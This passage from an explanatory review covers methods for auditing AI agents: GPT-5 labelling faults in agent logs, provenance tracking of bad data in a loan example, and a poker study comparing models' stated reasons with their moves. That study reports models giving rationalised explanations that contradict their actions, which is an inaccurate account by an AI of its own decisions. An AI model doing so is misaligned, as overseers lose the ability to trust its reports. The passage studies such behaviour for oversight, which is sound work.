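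They then studied two agents, one that handled airline bookings in the TAU-bench test and one that searched the web for answers in the AssistantBench test. GPT-5 read the log of every run, without being told whether the agent had succeeded, and looked for six kinds of fault, including choosing the wrong tool, departing from the plan, and losing track of the current state of the task.

In the airline test, losing track of the state was the fault most closely linked to failure. GPT-5 found it in 53 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5 per cent of the runs with this fault, compared with 73.5 per cent of the runs without it. Chaduvula and colleagues describe this as a 49 per cent reduction in the probability of success, which is a relative figure. The absolute difference is 36 percentage points, and the fault may not account for all of it, since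 difficult tasks could cause both the fault and the failure. The percentages imply 31 successes and 19 failures, although the paper elsewhere lists 28 and 22.

The researchers applied attribution by reducing each airline run to six yes-or-no values, one for each kind of fault, and training a simple statistical model to predict success from them. They then used SHAP to score the importance of each value. The scores gave a sensible overall ranking, with departing from the user's intent and losing track of the state at the top, but they could not show where a particular run had gone wrong. The researchers conclude that agents need explanations based on their logs.

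The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison does little to support it because the two methods performed different tasks. GPT-5 received the full log, while SHAP received six values that contained no information about individual steps. No method, including GPT-5, could have located a faulty step from those values alone. SHAP also explained the small statistical model rather than the agent.

A fairer test would apply attribution to a single decision by the agent. In the loan example, the bank could remove the credit record from the agent's input and have it decide again, then do the same with the debt figures, much as Debrief did with its simulated pilot. This test would have the same problem as before, because either fact is enough for a refusal, but it would at least examine the agent's own choice.

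The study is also limited evidence of how well logs locate faults, because the researchers report no human check of GPT-5's labels and did not plant faults at known steps to see whether it would find them. Vineis and colleagues mention that in 2025 leading models could not reliably find the faults that people had identified in agents' logs for TRAIL. Models have improved a great deal since then, but that result is still a reason to test GPT-5's labelling before relying on it.

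Some of GPT-5's labels had little to do with failure. In the airline test, it found incorrect use of tools more often in successful runs (45 per cent) than in failed ones (32 per cent). In the web test, it found that the agent had chosen the wrong tool in nearly half of the failures and in neither of the two successes, but with so few successes this could easily be chance. Even when a label correctly identifies an error, that error may not be why the run failed.

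### Where an agent's information came from

An auditor may also want to trace a mistake back to its source. Researchers have begun to apply the database idea of provenance to agents for this purpose. According to Vineis and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Hu and colleagues argues that assigning responsibility for what an agent does depends more on an explicit provenance record than on better benchmarks. Hu and colleagues had tested their approach only on a proof-of-concept system. Other work from 2026 uses logs to reconstruct how an error spread through a group of agents, or to find failures caused by contaminated information, which are undetectable from the final results alone.

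Suppose the lookup tool returns somebody else's income of 3,000, while the applicant earns 5,000. The correct debt ratio would be 0.3. If every log entry records its source, the auditor can find the file that the 3,000 came from. The agent's request to the calculator also contains 3,000, which is good evidence that the error passed into the ratio of 0.5.

The next link is harder to establish, because a language model can draw on everything in its input when it chooses an action. By contrast, a database query specifies which rows it combines, so the provenance of its answer follows from the query. A graph of every possible influence on the model would connect the refusal to every earlier entry in the log, including the missed payments, and would explain very little. To narrow the graph, somebody has to judge which entries mattered, or remove them one at a time and run the step again. Provenance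 for a language-model agent is therefore most reliable for the movement of data between tools and least reliable for the decisions in between.

Chaduvula and colleagues suggest keeping each explanation with the log entries it relies on and the results of any checks, such as whether a replay gave the same outcome. For the loan, the bank would file its letter to the applicant with the four log entries and a note that the agent had refused again in, say, nine of ten reruns. Someone who doubted the letter could then see what it was based on.

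### Comparing stated reasons with behaviour

Developers can also make an agent state its reasons before it acts, and then compare those reasons with what it does. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with language models playing poker. Before each move, the model wrote a short explanation and filled in a form with its intended action and the considerations behind it. It also scored each opponent on traits such as aggressiveness and updated these scores during the game.

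Some reasons for a poker move are easy to check. If a player claims to have folded because of a weak hand, a program can calculate the hand's chance of winning and compare it with the cost of staying in. Wang and colleagues audited explanations using a set of fixed rules and a language model. They classed an explanation as faithful if it fitted the action and the state of the game, as rationalised if it contradicted them or left out something important, and as uncertain if the case was borderline.

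Most explanations were faithful before any shared cards were dealt. Rationalised explanations became much more common once the first shared cards appeared, and their proportion stayed about the same for the rest of the hand. Wang and colleagues conclude that the players' explanations become less faithful as decisions get more complicated.

Their test measures less than faithfulness in the sense used here, because it compares the stated reason with the cards and not with the process inside the model. If a player folds because it misjudges its chances, a true explanation would contradict the calculation. A player could also give a reason that fits the cards but had no effect on its move.

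The auditors were also less reliable in the later stages, which may account for some of the apparent decline. Over the whole game, six language models' faithfulness scores correlated at only 0.29 to 0.39 with the fixed rules. The models and the rules used somewhat different information, so perfect agreement was unlikely. The models did much better on simpler judgements, such as whether a player had overestimated or underestimated an opponent's aggressiveness, which they got right at least 95 per cent of the time.

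Wang and colleagues used the opponent profiles for a more direct test. They changed one number in a profile, left everything else the same, and had the model choose its move again. They repeated this 50 times for each model and direction of change, and reran the unaltered decisions to measure how much the moves varied by chance. Changing the score for aggressiveness or risk tolerance changed the move in about a quarter of cases, and nearly 90 per cent of these changes were in the expected direction.

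This is better evidence than a convincing explanation, because it shows that something the agent wrote down affected what it did. At least some of the time, the profile works as an intermediate state in the decision. The cases where the move stayed the same are harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the profile, or its cards may have been so good that it would have made the same bet against anyone.
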